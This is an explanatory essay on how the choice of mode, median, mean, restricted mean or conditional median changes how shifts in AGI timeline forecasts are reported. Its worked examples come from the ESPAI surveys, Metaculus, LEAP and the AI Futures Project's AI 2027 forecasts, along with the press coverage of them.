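# How the Choice of Summary Statistic Changes Reported Shifts in AGI Timeline Forecasts

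## How a forecast of AGI becomes a single number

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do all, or nearly all, of the work that people can do. An AGI timeline forecast is someone's view of when it will arrive. Nearly all forecasters spread their probability over many years. They, a journalist, or the people running a survey then reduce that spread to one number, most often the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived.

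The choice of number matters most when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The date by which they gave it a 10% chance moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027. Both figures come from the same survey answers, analysed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). A reader who sees only the 50% dates will therefore think opinion changed much more than a reader who sees only the 10% dates.

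### One forecaster, one curve

Any such date summarizes an arrival distribution, which is a forecaster's probabilities for every possible date of AGI, including any probability that it never arrives. To keep the arithmetic short, the invented forecaster below considers only seven possible years and is sure that AGI will arrive in one of them.

| Year AGI arrives | Probability of that year | Probability that AGI has arrived by the end of that year |
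|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% | 35% |
| 2035 | 15% | 50% |
| 2040 | 15% | 65% |
| 2050 | 15% | 80% |
| 2060 | 10% | 90% |
| 2100 | 10% | 100% |

The right-hand column is a running total of the middle one. Plotted against time, it gives the cumulative curve, or cumulative distribution function (CDF). The curve never falls, because an AGI that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2035. If she gave a 20% chance to AGI never arriving, her curve would level off at 80%, and there would be no date by which she was 90% sure AGI would have arrived.

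You can read the curve in two directions. If you start from a date and go up to the curve, you get a probability by that date. For example, she gives AGI a 35% chance by the end of 2030. If you start from a probability and go across to the curve, you get a quantile date. Her 10% date is 2028, her 50% date is 2035, and her 90% date is 2060.

Both readings come from one curve, so a perfectly consistent person would give matching answers to either question. Real people don't, which means there is some noise in the curve before anyone summarises it. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and asked the other half how likely the milestone was within certain numbers of years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers. Researchers asked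 for a number of years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of human-level AI, while those asked for a probability gave a median of 30% for the same 20 years.

The 50% quantile date is called the median date. Our forecaster's median is 2035, meaning she thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as not. Her mode, or most likely year, is 2030, which has the largest probability in the middle column. That probability is only 25%, so she still thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. Her mean date, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, is 2045. It is ten years later than her median because a date as distant as 2100 raises the mean but doesn't move the median.

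The early tail is the part of the distribution that covers the next few years. It has no fixed boundary. In her forecast, it holds 10% of the probability if it stops at the end of 2028 and 35% if it stops at the end of 2030, so a claim about the early tail needs an end date.

Suppose she then moves the 15% she had placed on 2040 to 2030. Her median date moves five years earlier, from 2035 to 2030, and her mean date moves a year and a half earlier. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 rises from 35% to 50%, but her 10% date and her most likely year do not change. A journalist could honestly report a five-year shift, using the median, or no shift, using the 10% date or the most likely year.

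### Where the forecasts come from

The numbers in the opening example come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times, surveying people with recent papers in leading AI conferences or journals. The third round, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. The fourth went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio.hu, 2026).

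ESPAI has two questions about human-level AI, which go to different respondents. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about full automation of labor (FAOL), which exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is feasible rather than what employers adopt, and both exclude work for which being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury.

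Each ESPAI respondent gives three numbers, which are either dates or probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. Two parameters can match two points exactly but generally not three, and the misfit is occasionally large. Adamczewski shows a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve puts that chance at 99.98%. He also finds that a more flexible curve barely changes the combined result, so the misfit is a reason for caution about individual curves more than about the headline dates.

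On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, each person who answers a question about a date gives a whole probability distribution, and the site combines these into one. Its question about AGI had drawn nearly 2,000 responses when the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reviewed it. As of February 2026, the combined forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

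The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the spring of 2026 panelists gave a mixture, made up of a probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a forecast of the year this would happen if it does. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the experts' years as three quantile dates: 2039 for 25%, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%.

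Named forecasters choose their own format. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is the most prolific and uses more than one. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a probability by a date in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*: a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They also cited a median date from their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously given a 50% chance that an earlier milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers, would arrive before 2029.

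These sources define AGI differently. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote to the same post instead describes it as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Metaculus uses a four-part definition that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours considers that definition too strict, because robots lag behind, and too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

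Surveys can define the same term differently. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to the project's survey gave a median of 2030 for HLMI, defined as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. The 2047 date from ESPAI is for a harder milestone, because "every task" includes physical work.

Forecast dates also differ widely within ESPAI. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and you would expect the two to arrive close together. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. If a change of wording can shift the date by 69 years within one survey, subtracting one source's date from another's reveals little. It is safer to follow one question over time and measure how far its answers moved.

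### Four choices behind a reported shift

Even for a single question, someone has to choose which point of the distribution to report. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists several. He gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Quoting any one of those years would be accurate, but readers would get a very different picture depending on the year. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 survey, it summed up the change since 2022 as a drop of "1-5 decades" in the expected time to human-level performance. That range fits the 50% dates, which moved by 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL, but it doesn't reflect the two-year shift in the 10% date for HLMI.

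When the forecast comes from a crowd, someone also has to choose how to combine the individual forecasts. Grace and colleagues average everyone's cumulative probability curves and read the date off the result, whereas the AI Futures Project's survey takes the median of the forecasters' own medians. These two quantities are easy to confuse. ESPAI's 2047 is the year when the averaged curve crosses 50%, but both *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, and 80,000 Hours describe it as a median estimate, which sounds like the middle researcher's view.

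A forecast may also depend on a condition, which people tend to leave out when they repeat the number. LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100, and their 2050 date applies only if that happens. A panelist who gave exactly those two answers would see a 40% chance of that happening by 2050 (half of 80%), so her median date without the condition would be later than 2050. Other conditions concern events in the wider world. ESPAI's HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but its FAOL question does not. Lifland and colleagues say that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development, although their post calls for such a slowdown.

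Finally, a shift is a difference between two numbers, and both have to be the same kind of number. People get this wrong in several ways. One is to switch between a calendar date and a waiting time. Portfolio.hu reports that the time to a 50% chance of HLMI shrank from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 years in the 2024 one, a fall of 27 years. The date moved from 2061 to 2042, which is 19 years. The other eight years are the time that passed between the surveys. Labels can also be inconsistent, as when 80,000 Hours calls the same Metaculus series a mean in a caption and a median in the text.

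The most public mix-up so far involved the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* followed the year the group considered most likely for the arrival of very advanced AI. When the group later released a new forecasting model, *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared that year with a new figure based on median estimates and treated the difference as a change of mind. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* called the comparison wrong, but admitted that the group had not very prominently displayed the figures needed for a like-for-like comparison, which were its new most likely year and its old medians.

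## The most likely year and the median year of one forecaster

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI usually comes before her median date, sometimes by several years, because these forecasts tend to have a long tail of later dates. The newspapers that compared the year in the title of *AI 2027* with a later median would therefore have found a gap even if nobody had changed their mind.

Because AGI can't arrive in the past, someone who expects it in five years can be wrong by at most five years if it comes early, but by fifty or more if it comes late. So forecasters tend to put much of their probability on the next several years and spread the rest thinly over the following decades, which gives the distribution a long right tail. The mode, or most likely year, is where the distribution peaks. The median, which has half of the probability on each side, is later than the mode because so much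 of the probability is in the tail.

The lognormal distribution is a standard curve with this shape, and it makes the gap easy to calculate. A waiting time is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows an ordinary bell curve. Call the center of that bell curve m and its standard deviation s. Then, in years from the day of the forecast:

- mode = exp(m − s²)
- median = exp(m)
- mean = exp(m + s²/2)

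Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Take a forecaster with a median of 5 years and s = 1. Her mode is 5 divided by e, or 1.8 years, and her mean is 8.2 years. If she makes the forecast at the start of 2026, her most likely date is in late 2027, her median is the start of 2031 and her mean is in early 2034. She gives AGI only a 16% chance of arriving by her most likely date. (The mean has failings of its own, especially when a forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive.)

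The gap grows as she becomes less sure. With the same median and s = 0.5, her mode would be 3.9 years, not far short of the median. A change in her confidence alone can therefore move the mode. Suppose she decides that AGI is a bit further off and also becomes less sure, so that her median goes from 5 years to 6 and s goes from 1 to 1.2. Her mode falls from 1.8 years to 1.4, so her most likely date moves about five months earlier even though her median moves a year later.

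It makes sense that those two changes came together. A reader asked the forecasters at the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would make them more certain. They replied that it should on average, but that they might become less confident if timelines started to look longer. Their uncertainty would then spread over more years of the right tail, partly because they expect computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly further into the future.

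### A forecast that peaks in 2028

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, publishes whole distributions, so his forecasts show the gap between the most likely year and the median year. In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord described one of these forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. It predicts when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project calls such a system Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and treats it as AGI.

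Kokotajlo's most likely year for the arrival of TED-AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would have arrived by then. His median year was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 (the 10% date) to some time after 2050 (the 90% date).

Ord's forecast has an even longer tail than a lognormal curve. He puts the 10% date one year away, the median four years away and the 90% date about 25 years away. A lognormal curve with the same 10% date and median would reach 90% after 16 years.

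Ord also divides the same forecast by US presidential term. By Kokotajlo's numbers, the milestone has a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The most likely year, 2028, is in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one. So the mode depends on the length of the periods you use, while the median is the date by which half the probability has accumulated, however you divide the time.

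At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was between 10% and 27%. His 10% date fell in 2027, and his cumulative probability had reached only 27% by the peak of his distribution in 2028.

### How the scenario got its year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over first coding and then AI research, and becomes far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, within about a year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By February 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028, mainly because of a forecasting argument that Lifland and a collaborator were developing.

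*AI 2027* kept its original dates. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten at the launch in April 2025, Scott Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and would be annoying to change. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Lifland similarly said that moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that the whole team saw 2027 as at least close to the most likely year. His own median for AGI at the time was 2031.

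So the year was first one author's median and later a mode, though no one edited it. People understandably lost track of which it was. In *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, an online discussion of the scenario's accuracy, a commenter complained that the authors had repeatedly called the scenario faster than their mode. One of the authors replied that they had called it faster than their median, and that most of their modes were around 2027 or 2028.

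Another commenter in that discussion argued that if you give every step in a story its most likely timing, the story will tend to end too early. A step that goes well can save at most the time allotted to it, but a step that goes badly can add years. The author replied that the team had worked this way only in part, following what felt most likely at each point but also trying to keep the whole trajectory plausible.

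Lifland described the opposite danger on the podcast. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include such an event, although over three years the chance of at least one is about two in three (if the months are independent). A story built from the most likely outcome for each month can therefore be unlikely as a whole. The claim that 2027 was the modal year was narrower and did not cover how probable the plot was.

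### The headlines of January 2026

At the end of 2025, the group released a new forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new model's date for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the previous model's. *The Guardian* and several other newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later.

Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian version of *The Guardian*'s report, said that the team had given 2027 as its "most likely" date for fully autonomous coding but now expected it in the early 2030s, and superintelligence in 2034. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, another Romanian version, replaced "most likely" with a remark that the scenario was only one of the possibilities.

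Both outlets quoted only part of a post by Kokotajlo. He had written that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, that the authors' timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published it, and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Antena 3 included the sentence about timelines at publication but left out 2030. HotNews.ro included only the remark about things going slower, so its readers were not told that 2027 had never been the median of the published forecast.

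Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. His mode moved by about one year, from 2027 to the 2028 peak that Ord described. Lifland's median moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to the start of 2035. The reporters were right that the forecasts had moved later, but most of the seven-year gap between 2027 and 2034 came from comparing a mode with something other than a mode, and AGI with superintelligence.

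By default, the group's website showed a run of the new model with Lifland's parameter values. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that reporters took this run for Kokotajlo's view. At the time, Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, so "early 2030s" fits Lifland much better.

The authors admitted that their own presentation hadn't helped. In November 2025 they had added a note to the scenario's foreword explaining that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". That wording didn't give readers the years they needed to calculate the change. After the articles appeared, the authors published a history of their medians and switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's values.

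*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated the error in October 2026, after it had been corrected. It said that Kokotajlo had revised his median AGI timeline that January from 2027 to 2034. This presented his old mode, 2027, as a median and his date for superintelligence, 2034, as a date for AGI. The article was also out of date, because Kokotajlo had twice moved his forecasts earlier since January.

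### A model run is not a median

Reporters compared the 2027 mode with the date the model gives when you set every parameter to its median value. That date is neither a mode nor a median.

A forecasting model has many uncertain inputs, such as how fast AI's coding ability is growing and how much ability full automation requires. A forecaster gives each input a range of values with probabilities. To get a median date, the forecaster draws a random value for every input, runs the model, records the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median of the simulations is the date that half of the runs fall on or before. A quicker method is to set each input to its own median and run the model once, which is convenient for a website because it gives a single trajectory to plot and explain.

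If there were only one uncertain input, and a higher value always meant a later date, the two methods would give the same date. With several inputs, they can give very different dates. For example, AGI might require two consecutive stages of work, each with a 60% chance of taking 1 year and a 40% chance of taking 10 years, independently of the other. The median length of each stage is 1 year, so setting both stages to their medians gives AGI in 2 years. But AGI arrives that soon only if both stages are short.

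| Stages | Total time | Probability | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both quick | 2 years | 36% | 36% |
| One quick, one slow | 11 years | 48% | 84% |
| Both slow | 20 years | 16% | 100% |

The median total is 11 years, which in this case is also the most likely total, so the run at median values gives neither the median nor the mode. The commenter found the same problem in the scenario, where adding up the most likely time for each step put the ending too early.

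The error can also go the other way. If each stage had a 60% chance of taking 10 years and a 40% chance of taking 1 year, setting both stages to their medians would give a total of 20 years, but the median total would still be 11. So no standard correction can convert one number into the other.

The practical effect of this choice varies. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues used a simple extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, to forecast when an AI could replace a company's human researchers. They got either July or September 2027, depending on whether they accounted for uncertainty about the parameters. Two months is a small difference for AGI forecasts, but they warn that the difference is significant with some of their models.

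A forecaster's judgement can also move his median away from his model's output. In January 2026, Lifland's median for automated coding was about a year and a half later than the model's output because he allowed for mistakes and missing factors in the model. His median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the output because he thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after coding was automated.

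The "three to five years" in the announcement of the new model fairly described the difference between two models, but Lifland's own forecast moved less. In April 2025, when two versions of the old model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, his median was already 2030, so he had in effect made part of the correction in advance. His January median for automated coding, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032, a shift of roughly two years in his judgement.

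### Medians through 2026

The group updated its forecasts three times during 2026, moving them earlier each time. The table compares only medians and separates three milestones that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. TED-AI is the milestone Ord describes.

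| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | about 1.5 years sooner | about 1.5 years sooner |
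| Superhuman AI Researcher | before November 2026 | around the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's April report, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), attributes the first move mostly to faster progress in coding. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled human. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from every five and a half months to every four. He also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would have to handle, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

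In about three months, then, his TED-AI median gave back more than half of the delay that had made headlines in January.

The August move was smaller. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Until then, some of the authors had been ignoring the chance that governments would slow AI down, while their supplementary materials implied that they were allowing for it. From August, according to the AI Futures Project, every date assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That decision may explain some of the change between April and August, so I trust the direction of the move more than its exact size.

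In the August forecast, Kokotajlo's 10%, 50% and 90% dates for an Automated Coder were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030, or about 5, 15 and 44 months after the update. Each interval is roughly three times the one before, and a lognormal curve with s of about 0.85 fits all three. The lognormal formulas put that curve's peak around March 2027 and its mean in the middle of 2028. The peak, median or mean would each be an honest summary of the same forecast, but the peak and mean are more than a year apart.

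His colleague Brendan Halstead had the same 10% date, January 2027, but their forecasts differed after that. Halstead's median was January 2029, and his 90% date was January 2050, almost twenty years after Kokotajlo's.

The same update includes a run of a simpler model with its inputs set to their median values. AI currently makes coding twice as fast, the extra speed doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20 times. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, six months later than Kokotajlo's median. Part of this gap comes from the difference between models rather than the median inputs, because his own forecast is based on a fuller model in which the doublings speed up.

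By November, the year 2027 was in the headlines again. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that its AI progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Lifland and colleagues all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

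Kokotajlo's median for the harder milestone had moved earlier, from around the end of 2028, and Lifland's had moved about three years earlier. A reader who remembered November 2027 from the August update might think Kokotajlo's forecast hadn't changed, because that date was for an Automated Coder.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". This was a stronger claim than his forecast of April 2025, although "after all" suggests a return to it. In 2025 he considered 2027 the most likely single year for the explosion but gave it less than a 50% chance of happening by the end of that year. He now thought it probably would. The group's probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so at least one member had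 a median before the end of 2027 and at least one had a later median.

Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind this change because Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones. The group's methods also gave somewhat different dates. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched the 1.7 speedup, the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. An extrapolation from how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them gave mid-2028.

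The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the AI Futures Project had updated in the right direction but a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and says he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 unless someone slows development. That suggests a median some time in 2028. A headline writer could report that the AI Futures Project expects the milestone in 2027 and Mowshowitz doesn't, although their probabilities for that year may be only a few points apart.

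## Mean dates, "never" answers and conditional medians

A mode or a median can stay the same while large parts of a forecast change. The mean date is more likely to change because every possible year counts towards it, but this also means that the most distant dates influence it heavily.

The invented forecaster with seven possible years has a median of 2035 and a mean of 2045. She gives 10% to 2100, the last of those years. If she changes 2100 to 3000, her mean moves 90 years later, to 2135, and her median stays at 2035. If she instead gives that 10% to "never", she no longer has a finite mean date. Any year you substitute for "never" is too early, and the mean grows without limit as you substitute later ones. This happens even if she gives "never" only 0.1%.

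Real forecasters do give "never" some probability, for different reasons. Notes to a forecast by Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 80–90%, because some other catastrophe might come first. Others doubt that it is possible. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a vote at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". You can't calculate a mean from that, but the median answer is "more than 50 years". (A median can fail too. If 12 people had switched from "more than 50 years" to "never", the median would have been "never".)

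Sometimes the published numbers don't show how late the tail goes. Metaculus' question page *date of artificial general intelligence* at one point gave a median of November 2031 and a 2.3% chance of a date after 2199, where the scale ends. The median is the same however late that 2.3% falls, but the mean changes. Compared with putting the 2.3% at the median, putting it all in the year 2200 makes the mean about four years later, and putting it all in the year 3000 makes it 22 years later. If any of it means "never", the mean is infinite.

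### Four answers in the 2023 survey

Averaging across people causes the same problem as averaging across one person's possible dates. Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers from the half of ESPAI's 2023 respondents who were asked for a number of years.

| Chance of HLMI | Median answer | 15th to 85th percentile of answers | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 2 to 20 years | 41 years |
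| 50% | 20 years | 7 to 50 years | 1,310 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 15 to 100 years | about 457,000 years |

The last mean is longer than our species has existed, and probably no respondent intended a forecast like that. Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number, and Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years. Of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question, roughly 860 would have been asked for a number of years. Among 860 people, just four answers of 100 million years would add about 465,000 years to the mean, which is essentially all of it. If the team had used a billion years instead, the same answers would have produced a mean of around 4.6 million years.

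The 50% row seems to contain no "never" answers, because even one would have pushed the mean above 100,000 years. One answer of a million years would account for most of the 1,310.

For full automation of labor, the mean answer is over 500,000 years even for a 10% chance, while the median is 40 years. Means this large make the comparison with HLMI absurd. For a 50% chance, full automation of labor is about 600 times as far away as HLMI by the mean answers, but three and a half times as far by the medians (70 years against 20).

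The other half of the researchers gave probabilities, and their averages look sensible. The mean chance of HLMI within 10 years was 18%, compared with a median of 10%. Within 20 years it was 35% against 30%, and within 40 years it was 55% against 50%. Probabilities must fall between 0% and 100%, so no single answer can move the average far.

This is also why the survey's published curve doesn't depend on the number used to code "never". The curve averages *probabilities*, so someone who answers "never" to all three questions adds nothing to it in 2047, whether "never" is coded as 100 million years or a billion. Four people in 860 can't change the average at any date by more than about half a percentage point. Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the number they chose.

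The published forecast is stable partly because the curve fitting can turn a "never" answer into a date, though. The gamma curve fitted to each person's answers always climbs to 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20, but says she will never reach 90%. Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve can't fit three points, it tends to match two of them and ignore the 10% or 90% point. A gamma curve through her first two points reaches 90% after about 53 years, which replaces her "never" with a date in the 2070s.

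A mean date calculated from the published curves would be finite, but it would depend mostly on the far tail. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the curve for full automation of labor reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. Even if every arrival came as early as those three dates allow, the mean would be about 2220, more than a century after the median. The last 20% of the probability would account for over 80% of that average wait.

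For combining answers given in years, the median was the only method that Adamczewski was able to apply.

### Two headlines from one survey

Müller and Bostrom reported both the mean and the median. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups when HLMI would exist, and received 170 answers to 549 invitations. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is easier to achieve than ESPAI's version. For each probability, respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

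| Chance of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 |

The 50% row has a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081, and a newspaper could have reported either as the date by which experts expected human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom used the medians in their abstract. They explain that the means are later because an answer can be much later than the others but not much earlier. Changing one person's answer from 2040 to 3000 would move the mean for a 50% chance by about six years, while the median would move at most to the next later answer.

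The choice between median and mean even affects which group appears to expect HLMI sooner. The median date was 2050 among the most cited AI researchers and 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences. By the mean, however, the most cited researchers expected HLMI slightly sooner, in 2072 rather than 2073. They gave only 29 answers, so adding or removing a few distant dates could change which group has the later mean.

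The means are finite only because Müller and Bostrom excluded the "never" answers. If a respondent changed her answer from 3000 to "never", the mean would therefore move about six years earlier, even though she had become more doubtful. The rows also describe slightly different sets of people, because 163 respondents gave a year at the 50% level and 142 did at the 90% level.

A median can include the 28 "never" answers. If they are ranked after all the answers that gave a year, the median of the 170 answers is still a year, though it would be later than 2075.

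### Counting years up to a horizon

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. One of their solutions is the restricted mean, which counts time only up to a fixed horizon. For AGI, the restricted mean is the average number of years without AGI between now and that horizon. If AGI arrives after the horizon or never arrives, the whole period counts as years without it.

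Call the arrival time T and the horizon H, both measured in years from now, and let F(t) be the height of the cumulative curve after t years. The restricted mean is the average of whichever is smaller, T or H, and it equals an area:

restricted mean = average of min(T, H) = ∫₀ᴴ (1 − F(t)) dt

The integral is the area between the cumulative curve and the 100% line, from today to the horizon. Each year adds to the average in proportion to the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived, so a year with a 65% chance of no AGI adds 0.65 of a year.

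For the same forecaster, we measure time from the end of 2025 and set the horizon at the end of 2060. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that AGI arrives at the end of whichever year it comes in.

| Period | Length in years | Chance that AGI has not arrived | Years added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 3 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 2029–2030 | 2 | 90% | 1.80 |
| 2031–2035 | 5 | 65% | 3.25 |
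| 2036–2040 | 5 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 2041–2050 | 10 | 35% | 3.50 |
| 2051–2060 | 10 | 20% | 2.00 |
| Total | 35 | | 16.05 |

She expects, on average, about 16 of the 35 years to pass without AGI. This figure would be the same if she moved the 10% she gave to 2100 to the year 3000 or to "never".

Now suppose she moves the 15% she had placed on 2050 to 2040. Her 10% date and her chance of AGI by 2030 don't change. Her median date also stays at 2035, because a median depends only on where the curve crosses 50%. The restricted mean falls by a year and a half, to 14.55 years, because 15% of her probability has moved ten years earlier. Moving probability anywhere before the horizon changes the restricted mean in proportion to how much moves and how far.

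The result depends a good deal on the horizon. With a horizon at the end of 2035, her original forecast would give about 8 years out of a possible 10, and moving probability from 2050 to 2040 would have no effect. With a horizon at the end of 2100, it would give about 20 years, which matches her ordinary mean of 2045 because she puts no probability after 2100. But if her last 10% belonged on "never", each extra century of horizon would add another ten years, so a very distant horizon would let that 10% dominate the result. The horizon should be a date that matters for some decision, and it should be picked before anyone has seen which choice gives the more striking result.

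When you compare two forecasts, you also need to count from the same starting date. If a forecaster changes nothing, starting the count a year later shortens their restricted mean by one year. You can't calculate the restricted mean exactly from a median alone, or from two or three quantile dates. You need the whole curve up to the horizon, or an assumption about its shape between the points you have.

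### A median for the cases where AGI arrives

Another way to handle "never" answers is to ask people to assume that AGI will arrive and then give a date. The resulting median is finite however much they doubt that assumption, but it describes only the futures in which AGI arrives.

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 took this approach, with a separate question about the chance of arrival. The median expert, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported, gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 apply only if they do. To remove the condition approximately, you multiply each conditional probability by 80%:

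- by 2039: 25% × 80% = 20%
- by 2050: 50% × 80% = 40%
- by 2065: 75% × 80% = 60%

The unconditional curve crosses 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. An unconditional 50% corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional curve (50% divided by 80%). That is halfway from 50% to 75%, so a straight line between the two dates puts the unconditional median in 2057 or 2058. A reader who takes 2050 as the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance is therefore seven or eight years too early. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a 40% chance by 2047 (half of 80%).

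The remaining 20% includes AGI that arrives after 2100 and AGI that exists but that most of the panel doesn't recognize, so it isn't quite a "never" answer. Because the forecast depends on the panel's judgment, 2050 is a date for agreement among experts, which could come some years after the system itself.

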